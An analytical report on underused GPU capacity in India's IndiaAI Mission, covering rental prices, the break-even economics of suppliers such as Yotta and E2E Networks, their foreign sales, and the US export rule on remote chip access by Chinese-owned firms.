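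Some of the idle time may be harmless. A team may still be preparing its data or have reserved more GPUs than it needs at first. In other cases the supplier is late. In June 2025, fewer than half of Sarvam's GPUs were running, and Sarvam could not use the rest even if it wanted to.

#### Some of the chips may not be there

The 22% figure would be misleading if many of the 33,099 committed GPUs were not yet installed. Suppliers had installed about 17,300 by mid-2025. If they had added none since then, the 7,418 GPUs in use would be 43% of the installed total. They have almost certainly added some, so probably between 22% and 43% of installed GPUs were in use in early 2026.

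This matters for the plan to sell abroad because a supplier can't rent out a GPU it doesn't have. It also loses less money on a GPU it hasn't yet paid for than on one sitting idle in its data centre.

#### Users may want newer chips

According to Business Standard, 12,896 of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round were H100s, which Nvidia announced in 2022. Developers who can choose may prefer Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. The government seems to expect this, since in February it was looking to add 25,000 GPUs, mostly B200s, according to the Takshashila Institution.

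The chips' age can only be part of the explanation. Sarvam, the biggest known user, took H100s, and an older, cheaper chip is adequate for many jobs. Software compatibility could be a bigger problem. More than 6,000 of the chips on IndiaAI's list are Google's or Amazon's own designs, and teams often have to change software written for Nvidia GPUs before it will run on them.

#### Startups get computing time elsewhere

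Many Indian startups use Microsoft, Amazon or Google instead of the subsidised GPUs because their venture funding comes with free credits for those companies' clouds, according to The Ken's *India has two sovereign-AI programmes. One is official, the other isn’t*. A startup with credits pays nothing until they run out, so it has little reason to apply for an H100 at ₹92 an hour. India's GPU rental market is growing, but access to the mission's GPUs lags behind, according to Outlook Respawn (2026).

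If this is common, the official was right about the suppliers' problem but wrong to describe it as a lack of demand in India, because Indian companies would be using GPUs on other clouds. Some of these startups could become customers when their credits run out, but by then they will have built their products on another company's cloud, and moving takes time and money.

### Signs of stronger demand

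The subsidy that IndiaAI has promised grew from about ₹112 crore in mid-2025 to ₹761 crore late that year and ₹1,326 crore by May 2026, if all three figures count the same thing. These promises don't show how much the GPUs are being used, but so much approved work should eventually occupy more of them, unless users can't afford their own share of the cost.

Investors are also betting on Indian demand. Neysa, the smaller cloud firm in Netmagic's consortium, raised $1.2 billion in February 2026 and wants to buy around 20,000 Nvidia GPUs for local companies to use. Half the money is debt, which The Ken considers risky in a market where demand has so far fallen short.

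The government keeps announcing more GPUs. In February, Vaishnaw promised 20,000 within a week, according to Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026), but five weeks later the official total was still 38,231. These announcements are poor evidence of demand because officials set targets for the number of GPUs in the scheme and can meet them without anybody using the chips.

The best evidence against weak demand is a deal that E2E Networks, one of the suppliers, announced on 31 August 2026. It is a binding term sheet (an agreement on a deal's main terms) with an unnamed Indian "Sovereign AI company". Business Standard's *E2E Network inks Rs 1,000-cr AI infrastructure deal* (2026) gives the value as about ₹1,000 crore before taxes, for Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and related services until June 2029. That comes to about ₹88 crore a quarter, more than half of what E2E earned from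 all its customers in the quarter to June 2026.

E2E had installed these GPUs in May and was renting them out on a pay-as-you-go basis, according to Business Standard's *E2E Networks rises after signing Rs 1,000 crore AI infrastructure term sheet* (2026). So within about four months, an Indian customer had committed to renting them for almost three years. E2E was already growing before the deal. Its revenue in the June quarter was ₹156.76 crore, more than four times that of a year earlier, and it made a profit of ₹43.88 crore after a small loss.

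This is a big change from the spring, when The Ken reported that E2E's GPU utilisation had fallen sharply in recent quarters. Both reports can be true, because a company that installs many new GPUs will have a lower utilisation rate until customers arrive, even if it rents out more hours than before. The revenue figures don't separate Indian customers from any that E2E has abroad.

E2E's ₹1,000 crore deal is too small to fill the mission's idle capacity. If the GPUs are B200s and E2E charges the official fourth-round price of about ₹291 an hour, the money would pay for roughly 1,400 of them to run continuously until June 2029. More than 25,000 GPUs were idle in early 2026. The deal is also for the newest generation of chips, so it does little for suppliers that mostly have H100s. And the unnamed customer may be one of the model builders that the mission supports. If so, part of the ₹1,000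 crore could be public money, and the deal would be weaker evidence that private Indian companies want to pay for GPUs.

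## What would the suppliers have to charge abroad?

An Indian supplier could probably rent an H100 to a foreign customer for about $2.50 an hour. That is about 50% more than the mission's L1 price, but still a little less than the same chip costs elsewhere. Suppliers need to charge foreigners more because, at L1 prices, they have to keep their chips busy most of the time to earn back what they paid for them, and the mission's users don't come close to using the chips' full capacity. An official said the reason is that the government subsidises the L1 price, but this doesn't seem to be right.

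### L1 prices and world prices

At about ₹93 to the dollar, the average L1 price of ₹115 comes to $1.24 an hour. The single-chip prices in Business Standard's October article come to $1.51 for an H100 (₹140), $1.81 for AMD's MI300X (₹168) and $0.61 for Intel's Gaudi 2 (₹57). The SXM version of the H100 costs $1.65 (₹153).

Four days after the article appeared, an index of completed H100 SXM rentals was at $2.74 an hour. The median advertised price for an H100 that week was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers presumably negotiate discounts, so $2.74 is the better guide to what a supplier would earn. The L1 price is 40% below that figure.

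The research firm AIMultiple collects advertised prices for several chips. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing time, quotes AIMultiple's median prices for August 2026. The table compares these with the latest known L1 prices.

| Chip | L1 price, ₹ per hour | L1 price, $ per hour | Median advertised price, $ per hour | L1 as a share of the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 (L1 for SXM) | 153 | 1.65 | 3.38 | 49% |
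| Nvidia H200 (L1 for SXM) | 140 | 1.51 | 4.47 | 34% |
| Nvidia B200 | 291 | 3.13 | 6.22 | 50% |

Suppliers with H200s have the most to gain in percentage terms. For the B200, the August median is about $3 an hour above L1. Yotta lists 8,192 B200s, and if it rented them all out around the clock at the median, it would earn roughly $220 million a year more than at L1. So it would have little reason to keep B200s available for Indian users unless its contract required it to.

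The official also said that L1 prices were much lower than GPU prices "anywhere else", which is too strong. In September, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a website that shows the cheapest offer for each chip, listed the MI300X at $1.11, well under the L1 price of $1.81. The site's cheapest offers, which included an H100 SXM for 16 cents, are a poor guide to what a company training a model would pay, and they probably include "spot" rentals, where the provider can take the machine back at short notice. But for the MI325X, a newer AMD chip, the first-round L1 price of ₹188, or $2.02, was lower than the site's cheapest offer of $2.88.

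The government's comparisons make the discount look bigger than it was. In January 2025 MeitY put the market price of an H100 SXM at ₹480 an hour, about $5.55 at the time. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives on-demand prices of $2.70 to $3.00 for that quarter. E2E's winning bid of ₹170, then just under $2, was about 30% cheaper than that, not 65% cheaper as the ministry's list claims.

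Foreign customers may also have to pay to move their data. Bidders under the mission offered to move data in and out of their data centres free, but MeitY gives a market price of ₹14.82 per gigabyte for moving it out. At that price, a foreign customer who moved out 100 terabytes would pay about $16,000, on top of roughly $60,000 for 24,000 GPU-hours at $2.50. Suppliers may have to waive such charges to compete.

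### Long contracts, and prices during 2026

Customers who commit for longer usually pay less per hour. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis found that the middle half of one-year H100 contracts cost between $2.10 and $2.70 an hour, typically with a quarter paid in advance. E2E's first-round L1 price for a one-year reservation was ₹130 ($1.40) an hour.

That gap was new. One-year prices had been falling since early 2024, as the SemiAnalysis figures show:

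| Period | One-year H100 contract, $ per hour |
| --- | --- |
| January–March 2024 | 2.50–3.10 |
| January–March 2025 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 |

SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February on. *The Great GPU Shortage*, also by SemiAnalysis, puts the rise in rental prices at 40% and attributes it mainly to demand for Anthropic's models, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. Use of open models also rose sharply, and AI companies spent newly raised capital on GPUs.

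In October 2025 a supplier renting out H100s for a year at L1 was giving up very little, since the cheaper foreign contracts cost only a few cents an hour more. By April 2026 it was giving up at least 70 cents an hour. Business Standard doesn't report when the suppliers asked to sell abroad, but if they did so after the winter, higher prices abroad may have motivated them as much as weak demand in India.

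Long contracts aren't always cheaper, though. The price-data company Silicon Data found in the spring that some customers would pay more than the current rate to secure GPUs for later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A supplier with thousands of idle chips could have profited from such customers.

Since then, prices have risen much faster for new chips than for older ones. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives AIMultiple's median for chips released since 2024, such as the B200, as $5.45 in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100, H200, A100 and L40S, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Both medians depend partly on which chips providers list in a given month. Most of the chips on IndiaAI's list belong to the older group, so their owners will mostly miss the steepest price rises.

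Rental prices may now be starting to fall. In the week to 28 November, prices for the H100 and H200 still rose, but the B300, one of Nvidia's most expensive chips, fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX, which rents out large numbers of GPUs, cut its price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. He adds that Anthropic has handed back chips and that new US curbs on Chinese companies could free up more. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks and cites brokers who said some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed.

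None of this had affected H100 prices by the end of November. But customers will pay less for an H100 if they can get a Blackwell chip for less, so an Indian supplier that waits for a formal government order before looking for foreign customers could find a weaker market.

### Does the subsidy explain the low L1 price?

The suppliers probably would not have to charge more abroad to make up for losing the subsidy. Under the 2024 bid document, which Business Standard quotes, the subsidy covers part of the user's bill, so the supplier of an H100 SXM receives ₹153 an hour with or without it.

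The official may have been thinking of the subsidised rate, about ₹92 for that chip, which suppliers couldn't offer abroad because nobody would make up the difference. It is more plausible that he meant companies bid low only because the mission brought them customers, and would never have offered such prices on the open market. In that case, the suppliers are granting the discount themselves, in return for business they mostly haven't received.

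Cheap electricity explains little of why the bids were so low. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws 1.5 kilowatts, and power costs ₹8 per kilowatt-hour, an hour's electricity costs ₹12, or 13 cents. Even free power would close only an eighth of the $1.09 gap between the L1 price and the October index. The age of the chips doesn't explain the gap either, because the index covers the same chip. However, older and smaller chips do pull down the ₹115 average.

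The bidding rules probably matter more. When a company with few chips, like Cyfuture, bids low, the others have to accept a poor price or get no subsidised customers.

Timing also played a part. When the first bidders named their prices, the price of a one-year H100 contract had fallen about 30% in a year. A bidder who expected another year like that would have forecast a price of around $1.35 by early 2026, and ₹130 for a one-year reservation would have looked reasonable. Instead, prices rose and the rupee weakened from about ₹86 to ₹93 to the dollar. Nvidia charges in dollars, so a weaker rupee raises costs for suppliers that still have chips to buy or dollar loans to repay. Foreign customers would presumably pay in dollars, which would help these suppliers even at the same price.

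### Can suppliers live on the L1 price?

It depends mostly on how many hours they sell. A year has 8,760 hours, so the price at which a supplier breaks even is:

price per GPU-hour = (yearly capital cost + yearly running cost) / (8,760 × utilisation)

Capital cost is the price of the equipment spread over the years it stays useful, and running cost covers power, staff and maintenance. Halving utilisation nearly doubles the break-even price, because the chips cost nearly as much when they are idle as when they are in use.

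A server with eight H100s cost $250,000 to $320,000 in August 2026, according to guides collected by IntuitionLabs, or $31,250 to $40,000 per GPU. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* gives a consistent price of $25,000 to $35,000 for a single card without the server. Spread over five years, the hardware alone costs $0.71 to $0.91 per GPU-hour at full use and $1.19 to $1.52 at 60% utilisation. The next table repeats the calculation for newer chips, using IntuitionLabs' server prices, and shows what share of its hours a supplier would have to sell at L1 to recover the cost of the server.

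| Chip | Server cost per GPU | Hardware cost per hour at full use | L1 price | Utilisation needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 SXM | $31,250–40,000 | $0.71–0.91 | $1.65 | 43–56% |
| H200 SXM | $40,000–52,500 | $0.91–1.20 | $1.51 | 61–80% |
| B200 | $50,000–62,500 | $1.14–1.43 | $3.13 | 37–46% |

These shares are too low because they leave out interest, power, staff, buildings and the network between servers. If a supplier borrows the money at 10% a year and pays 13 cents an hour for power, an H100 costs $1.07 to $1.33 per hour at full use. To cover that cost at the L1 price, the supplier has to rent it out 65% to 81% of the time.

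The mission's users took up between 22% and 43% of the installed GPUs in early 2026. At the upper end of that range, an H100 supplier would need $1.66 to $2.12 an hour to cover the hardware alone, which is more than the L1 price. Some suppliers surely have other Indian customers, so their total utilisation is higher. A company that relied on the mission alone would lose money on most of its chips.

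Foreign sales would lower the utilisation a supplier needs to cover its costs. Suppose a supplier rents out its H100s to mission users for 22% of the time at $1.65, and sells some of the remaining hours abroad at $2.47, which is 50% above L1 and 10% below the October index. It would cover the costs above by selling another 29% to 39% of its hours abroad, for a total utilisation of 51% to 61%, compared with 65% to 81% without foreign sales.

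Five years is an important assumption. A supplier that wanted its money back within the 36 months of its empanelment would have to sell 72% to 93% of its H100 hours at L1, and more to cover power and interest. But Ornn Data argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) that older Nvidia chips stay useful for longer than accountants usually assume, because they can run open-weight models (models that anyone can download). The H100 market supports this so far, since customers paid more to rent the four-year-old chip in spring 2026 than they had the previous autumn.

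The break-even price matters most when a company is deciding whether to buy more chips. Once it has paid for them, it is better off selling an idle hour at any price above the cost of running the machine than leaving it unsold. So a supplier with empty servers doesn't have to charge foreigners more than L1, and it might sensibly accept less than $2.50 if it can't find anyone at that price. It couldn't do this for long, because it would never earn enough to replace its chips.

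### Yotta's planned order

Yotta wants to buy far more chips than it has now. It is preparing to order 50,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs for about $7.5 billion, including networking and related equipment, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). Its chief executive, Sunil Gupta, also plans to order 45,000 Blackwell-generation GB300s and spend $750 million on data-centre construction. He expects the 120-megawatt site in Delhi to start operating between May and August 2027. In late August Yotta was still "in the process of ordering", so the price and quantity could change.

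At $150,000 per Vera Rubin GPU, the hardware costs $30,000 a year over five years. If the GPU runs all 8,760 hours of the year, that is $3.42 (₹318) an hour, already more than the L1 price of a B200. At 60% utilisation, the cost rises to $5.71 (₹531) an hour.

That figure excludes power, staff, interest and the building. If the 50,000 chips use all 120 megawatts, each uses 2.4 kilowatts, which costs about 21 cents an hour at ₹8 per kilowatt-hour. The break-even price rises to about $5.20 at full use and $8.60 at 60% use once electricity, the $750 million for construction and interest at 10% are included.

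There is no established rental price for Vera Rubin chips yet. The previous generation's B300 had a median advertised price of $7.98 in August, so $8.60 doesn't look impossible. Vera Rubin chips are also much faster, with a 3.5-fold improvement over Blackwell in training, according to Business Standard. If customers get that improvement, $8.60 buys as much training as $2.46 spent on a Blackwell chip. This would be good for Yotta's new data centre but bad for its 8,192 B200s, which already cost $3.13 an hour at L1.

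Lenders usually want long contracts before they finance a project this big, and long contracts can pay far less. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay per year for a megawatt of AI computing. CoreWeave, an American GPU cloud company, gets about $40 million on contracts of three to six months. The Australian company IREN gets over $20 million on three-year contracts, and the five-year contracts in the comparison pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million.

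Yotta's costs, including interest but not power or staff, come to about $18 million per megawatt per year. Only the highest-paying of the five-year contracts would cover that. Most of the others are for older, cheaper chips, so Yotta could ask for more than they pay. But it would probably need either an unusually good long contract or a series of short ones, and prices could fall before each renewal.

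Indian users of the mission couldn't pay for Yotta's new GPUs. Recovering $7.5 billion over five years takes $1.5 billion a year, about three times what the mission set aside for computing over its five-year term. Yotta will have to find most of its customers for the new GPUs outside the mission, whatever the government decides about the existing ones.

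## Are the suppliers already selling to foreign customers?

At least two of the suppliers, Yotta and E2E Networks, were selling abroad well before the October article. Together they have 46% of the chips on IndiaAI's list. Nvidia had been using Yotta's GPUs since about the start of 2025, and E2E reported a $7.7 million American order to the stock exchange in April 2026. Either they didn't need the government's permission or they went ahead without it. The plan officials described in October would therefore change little for them, unless it concerns the GPUs they have promised to the mission.

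### Yotta's foreign revenue

Nvidia makes Yotta's GPUs and rents some of them for its cloud service, DGX Cloud. The service had been using Yotta's GPUs for a year when Yotta (2026) announced a much larger deal with Nvidia on 18 February. Sunil Gupta, Yotta's chief executive, calls Nvidia "a huge customer" in Outlook Business' *Soft Government Nudge, India Demand Led Us to Decide to List*, and says Yotta serves Nvidia's European customers from India.

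In the same interview, from the first half of 2026, Gupta said Yotta wanted to list its shares in India because "all my market is India". But within months, Yotta's chairman, Darshan Hiranandani, told Bloomberg that clients paying in dollars had provided about 20% of revenue last year and that he expected that share to reach 80% next year, according to Outlook Business. He also told Business Standard that 75% of this year's revenue would come from global companies, according to a summary of the interview on the website AskFuzz.

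The 75% and the 80% measure different things. A global company can pay in rupees, for example when its Indian subsidiary rents ordinary data-centre space. Yotta also provides such space to large foreign technology firms, so the share of its GPU time that goes to customers abroad could be well below 75%. The 20% is for a completed year, but the other two figures are forecasts from a company that has hired banks for a share sale of up to $900 million and wants investors to expect growth.

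A jump from 20% to 75% in a year is still possible because the new Nvidia contract alone is worth over $250 million a year, but it depends on when the GPUs for that contract start running. Yotta first promised them for August 2026, and an April announcement moved the date to 30 September. In Entrepreneur India's *‘We Continue to Evaluate Interest from Institutional Investors’* (2026), published in July, Gupta expected to have more than 40,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs within four months and about 85,000 GPUs by March 2027.

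### What Nvidia pays

Nvidia's new contract is worth more than $1 billion over four years and covers part of a cluster of 20,736 B300 GPUs near Delhi. Rediff's *Gorilla Technology Boosts AI Infrastructure Collaboration With Yotta* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at roughly half. Half the cluster running continuously for four years would provide about 363 million GPU-hours, so a price of $1 billion would work out to about $2.75 per GPU-hour.

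That is surprisingly cheap, given that the L1 price for a B200, an older chip, is $3.13 and the median advertised price of a B300 was $7.98 in August. The total is given only as "over $1 billion", and $1.14 billion would bring the price up to $3.13. But the official's claim that suppliers can't offer foreigners the L1 price doesn't seem to hold for a customer that rents 10,000 GPUs for four years.

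In return, Yotta gets steady income. Rediff describes the deal as a four-year commitment, so Nvidia, unlike IndiaAI, presumably has to pay even when its GPUs are idle. Yotta puts the cost of the whole cluster at more than $2 billion, or about $96,000 per GPU. By the end of the contract, Nvidia's payments would roughly cover the purchase price of its half but leave little for electricity, staff and interest. Yotta's profit would then depend on what it could charge for four-year-old chips.

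The contract is weaker evidence of foreign demand than one with an independent customer would be, because Nvidia earns money by selling the GPUs, and its promise to rent half of them back makes the purchase easier to finance. But if Gupta is right about the European customers, somebody abroad does use the computing time.

### Gorilla Technology provides GPUs and doesn't rent them

Gorilla Technology, a British company that until recently sold mainly security and AI software, has also signed large agreements with Yotta. Gorilla provides GPUs that Yotta installs and operates in India, so Gorilla is a supplier to Yotta rather than a foreign customer.

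The first agreement, from March 2026, covers about 640 servers with more than 5,000 B200s. Yotta (2026) announced on its website that Gorilla expects to earn over $500 million from it over five years, or about $2.23 per GPU-hour. If Yotta owes Gorilla this money regardless of how much the GPUs are used, it would have to rent them out 71% of the time at the L1 price to cover the payments, before any costs of its own. If the two companies share the revenue instead, Gorilla bears part of the loss from idle hours. They describe the arrangement only as a long-term commercial model, which could mean either.

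The second agreement, from April, concerns the 20,736 B300s that Yotta had announced in February. Gorilla's statement, carried by the trading platform Webull, gives $2.8 billion as the value of the project under agreements with customers, which is money Gorilla hopes to receive. Rediff instead reported that Gorilla was investing that amount in the chips.

It isn't clear where all of the $2.8 billion would come from. If Nvidia pays a little over $1 billion, other customers would have to pay up to $1.8 billion for the other half of the cluster, or about $5 per GPU-hour over four years. Yotta has promised more than 10,000 of the B300s, nearly all of that half, to the IndiaAI Mission. The mission's price for a B200 is far below $5 an hour, and its users have left most of the existing GPUs idle. Perhaps that sum covers more than four years, or Yotta expects to rent some of these GPUs to someone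 else.

Gorilla couldn't have bought the cluster with its own money. It had about $19 million in cash in the spring, according to MarketBeat, and wanted to borrow against individual projects. It then raised $107 million for GPUs through a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, according to eaapartners' *gorilla technology group inc*. By the end of June it had $179.4 million, less than a tenth of what Yotta says the B300s cost. Lenders will have to provide most of the rest, and Nvidia's commitment is probably what would persuade them.

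Gorilla's accounts also suggest a slow start. Pulse 2.0's *Gorilla* reports that the company spent about $14.1 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. That would buy fewer than 300 B200s at the server prices IntuitionLabs collected, although Gorilla had promised to deliver the first phase by the end of July. It may have leased the rest, or bought them in July. Gorilla is aiming for total revenue of $450 million to $500 million in 2027. If customers paid the $2.8 billion from the two Yotta agreements over four or five years, those agreements would bring in more than that each year, so Gorilla either expects delays or won't count all of the money as its own revenue.

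### E2E Networks

E2E's foreign business is smaller but better documented, because E2E is listed and must disclose large orders. E2E Networks' *Intimation under Regulation 30, SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations, 2015* (2026), a notice to the National Stock Exchange dated 29 April, describes a six-month order worth $7.7 million. The customer, which E2E doesn't name, is an American company that specialises in training large models.

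The next known foreign order came on 28 November. An unnamed developer of foundation models agreed to pay E2E Networks $14.63 million over 36 months, according to Yadav's *E2E Networks Bags ₹136 Crore International Order*, which is based on E2E's exchange filing. That averages about $557 an hour over the 26,280 hours in three years. At an assumed price of $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, this would rent roughly 190 to 280 GPUs around the clock.

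E2E has about 5,100 GPUs, according to Quartr's *E2E Networks Q2 26/27 earnings summary* (2026), so the new order would occupy around 5% of them. The order is worth about 5% of E2E's revenue, which was ₹223.8 crore in the quarter to September, as Free Press Journal's *E2E Networks Q2 FY27 revenue jumps to ₹2,238 Mn* reports. The Indian contract that E2E announced in August is about seven times as large. At the same assumed prices, the April order would have paid for more GPUs than the new one, between 590 and 880, but only until late October. If the American customer didn't renew, the November order replaces about a third of that business.

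E2E has foreign sales beyond the two orders. In E2E Networks' *Q1 FY27 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), held on 22 July, managing director Tarun Dua said international customers had provided about 37% of revenue, and the IndiaAI Mission 20% or 21%. He seems to have meant the quarter that had just ended. An analyst on the call gave the shares for the quarter before that, and Dua didn't correct the figures. The table applies these percentages to E2E's revenue.

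| Source of revenue | January–March 2026, ₹ crore | April–June 2026, ₹ crore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IndiaAI Mission | 38 | 32 |
| International customers | 38 | 58 |
| Other Indian customers | 19 | 67 |
| Total | 96 | 157 |

E2E earned ₹58 crore from abroad in the June quarter, almost twice what it earned from the mission. If the American customer spread its payments evenly, its order would have contributed about ₹24 crore of that, so E2E must have had other foreign customers.

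The fastest growth came from Indian customers outside the mission, whose spending more than tripled. This is hard to reconcile with the official's complaint about uptake in India, because at E2E, at least, the mission was the weak part of Indian demand. The first column depends on an analyst's round numbers, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the pattern.

E2E is now building a foreign sales business, and has set up a Delaware subsidiary to sell to and support customers outside India. On 2 November it launched Blaze, a service that runs open AI models for customers anywhere and charges per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). *E2E Networks Launches Blaze AI Inference Service* (Hart, 2026) reports that Blaze runs on a cluster of 1,024 Blackwell GPUs. A foreign startup can use it without committing to any GPU-hours. This is riskier for E2E, because it earns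 nothing from Blaze when no requests come in. Blaze also does little to sell time on E2E's older chips.

### Why would a foreign company rent GPUs in India?

The simplest reason for foreign customers to buy from Indian suppliers is that GPUs are scarce elsewhere. On-demand H100s were sold out from February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Gupta also says that Yotta has solved the problem of getting enough power. It has its own substations, and he says it can expand its Mumbai campus to 2 gigawatts and its Greater Noida campus to 250 megawatts. That would appeal to customers who can't find enough electricity for a data centre in the United States or Europe.

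Some work has come to India because of uncertainty in West Asia. Hiranandani told Business Standard that AI projects planned for that region had moved elsewhere, including to Yotta, but that the benefit was "on a temporary basis". If he is right, some of this year's foreign revenue could disappear when the region settles down. Customers who rent by the month could leave quickly, unlike those bound by long contracts.

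Sellers also present India as politically safe. Yotta's February announcement describes computing capacity spreading across "trusted regions", and Gupta says India avoids the extremes and keeps the respect of other countries. Dua similarly argues that if customers run open models on E2E's machines, no distant private company can cut them off. That argument is stronger for Indian customers, because E2E is itself a distant private company to customers in America or Europe.

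All of these explanations come from people with GPUs to sell, except SemiAnalysis' figures on the shortage. Nvidia is the only buyer here to have given its own reasons, and it also sells GPUs. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Yotta's announcement that more capacity in India would strengthen Nvidia's presence in the region. He didn't mention shortages or price, but the price, roughly $2.75 an hour for a B300, may well have mattered. India's tax holiday for foreign cloud companies could be another attraction.

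### Are foreign customers using the mission's GPUs?

No source directly shows that the suppliers are already selling to foreign customers. At least on paper, Yotta has divided the B300s in its new cluster, with about half for Nvidia and more than 10,000 set aside separately for the mission. IndiaAI's undated list doesn't show those B300s among Yotta's main holdings, so Yotta may not have provided the mission's share yet.

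Nvidia may have been using some of the older GPUs that Yotta offered the mission. Yotta had "over 10,000" Nvidia GPUs running in February 2026. It appears to have offered the mission 9,216 in the first round, which is its 17,408 listed chips minus the 8,192 B200s that nobody offered until later. CRN Asia's *Gorilla Technology to deploy over 5,000 GPUs in India AI infrastructure deal* gives the same number for Yotta's commitment. (It links Gorilla's first 5,000 GPUs to that commitment, but they are B200s, so they fit better with the 8,192 that Yotta offered in the second round.) If Yotta had installed all 9,216 by February, it had perhaps 1,000 GPUs left for Nvidia and every other customer outside the mission, which seems too few for "a huge customer". Either some of the mission's GPUs were late, or Nvidia was using some of them.

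The case is a little stronger for E2E. Of its 5,100 GPUs, 3,401 are on IndiaAI's list, which leaves about 1,700. Those 1,700 include 1,024 B200s that went into service only in mid-May. If E2E had served all its customers outside the mission from the 1,700, it would have had to rent out each GPU day and night in the June quarter, at an average of about $5.10 an hour, to earn the revenue in the table. That is more than the median advertised hourly price of an H100 or H200, and no provider sells every hour.

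So E2E was probably renting some of its mission GPUs to other customers. The estimate could be wrong if E2E had not yet installed all the chips on the list, and it ignores E2E's small income from servers without GPUs. It also doesn't separate Indian customers from foreign ones. But foreign customers provided almost half of the revenue from outside the mission, and E2E had no obvious reason to keep them off particular machines.

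E2E seems to have a lot of freedom in how it allocates its GPUs. On the July call, an analyst asked whether it had committed its new B200s to the mission or to its own platform. Dua replied that E2E was still working with customers and would know in a couple of weeks. Less than six weeks later, it announced the ₹1,000 crore deal for Blackwell GPUs.

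## What rules govern the sale of computing time from India?

Indian suppliers can sell GPU time to most foreign customers, and they probably never needed the Indian government's permission. The firmest limit comes from the United States, which since 19 November 2026 has required suppliers to get a licence before renting large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies. That rule took effect five weeks after officials described a plan to serve customers anywhere in the world. India's new tax holiday helps foreign cloud companies, but Indian suppliers still pay tax on what they earn from those companies.

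### The mission's contract

E2E could wait until the summer to decide whether its new B200s would serve the mission or other customers, so its contract left it free to sell those chips' computing time elsewhere. It is less clear how much freedom a supplier has with GPUs it has already offered to the mission.

The tender notice from IndiaAI, which lists four corrigenda (official amendments), doesn't mention a duty to keep GPUs available for approved users or a ban on renting them to anyone else. Inc42 quotes one relevant sentence from the full request for empanelment: IndiaAI "will approve the end users who can access these cloud-based AI services". This probably means only that IndiaAI decides who rents the machines through the mission, at the mission's prices, though a broad reading could be that nobody else may use them.

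The payment terms also suggest that suppliers have no duty to keep GPUs available for IndiaAI, since it pays nothing for idle hours and such a duty would be expensive. On the earlier estimates of hardware and interest costs, 1,000 H100s left idle for a year cost their owner roughly $8 million to $11 million. A company could accept losses at that rate for a few weeks between projects, but hardly for three years.

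Suppliers probably still have some obligation, because IndiaAI can't share out users' requests without knowing how much capacity each company has committed. But the six-month deadline in the first round was for getting the chips ready, and the notice doesn't set one for handing a GPU to an approved user who asks for it later. If a supplier has to do that within a day, it can't safely promise the same GPU to a foreign customer for three years. With a month's warning, it could rent the GPU out for short periods between requests.

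The location of the machines is less of a problem. The suppliers' known data centres are all in India, but foreign customers can use them over the internet, so selling abroad doesn't require moving any servers.

The value of the reported permission depends on these terms. If the contract reserves GPUs for the mission, the permission is valuable because it could free many of the 20,461 GPUs that IndiaAI had not assigned to any project in early 2026. But such a change should leave a written record, because companies bid on the original terms, and those that lost or did not bid could complain that the government had improved the deal afterwards.

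If the contract doesn't reserve the GPUs, the suppliers were already free to sell abroad and official approval only reassures them. This explanation seems likelier, because Yotta and E2E both sold abroad openly, and E2E announced its American order to the stock exchange, which would be strange if the sale broke a government contract. Approval may still be useful to a company that hopes to win part of the five-year government purchase and doesn't want to look as if it is neglecting Indian users.

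### The American rule on Chinese customers

American export law continues to apply to an advanced chip after it leaves the United States, so it covers GPUs in Mumbai or Noida. Chinese companies needed a licence to buy an H100, but until November they could rent one in another country without a licence. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export. BIS repeated this in 2014.

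In May 2026 BIS confirmed that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's Indian subsidiary would therefore need a licence to buy H100s, but it could apparently still rent them from Yotta without one.

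The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes most of that gap. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give certain companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China (including Hong Kong). In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking who will use the chips.

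The rule also covers indirect access, such as when an Indian supplier rents GPUs to a cloud company in Singapore that rents them on to a Chinese AI lab. Data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them. BIS decides on licence applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network.

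Chips that were in India before November aren't exempt. If a data centre starts providing significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies after the chips were exported, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, then needs a licence. A data centre that was already providing it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue, "or face future export restrictions".

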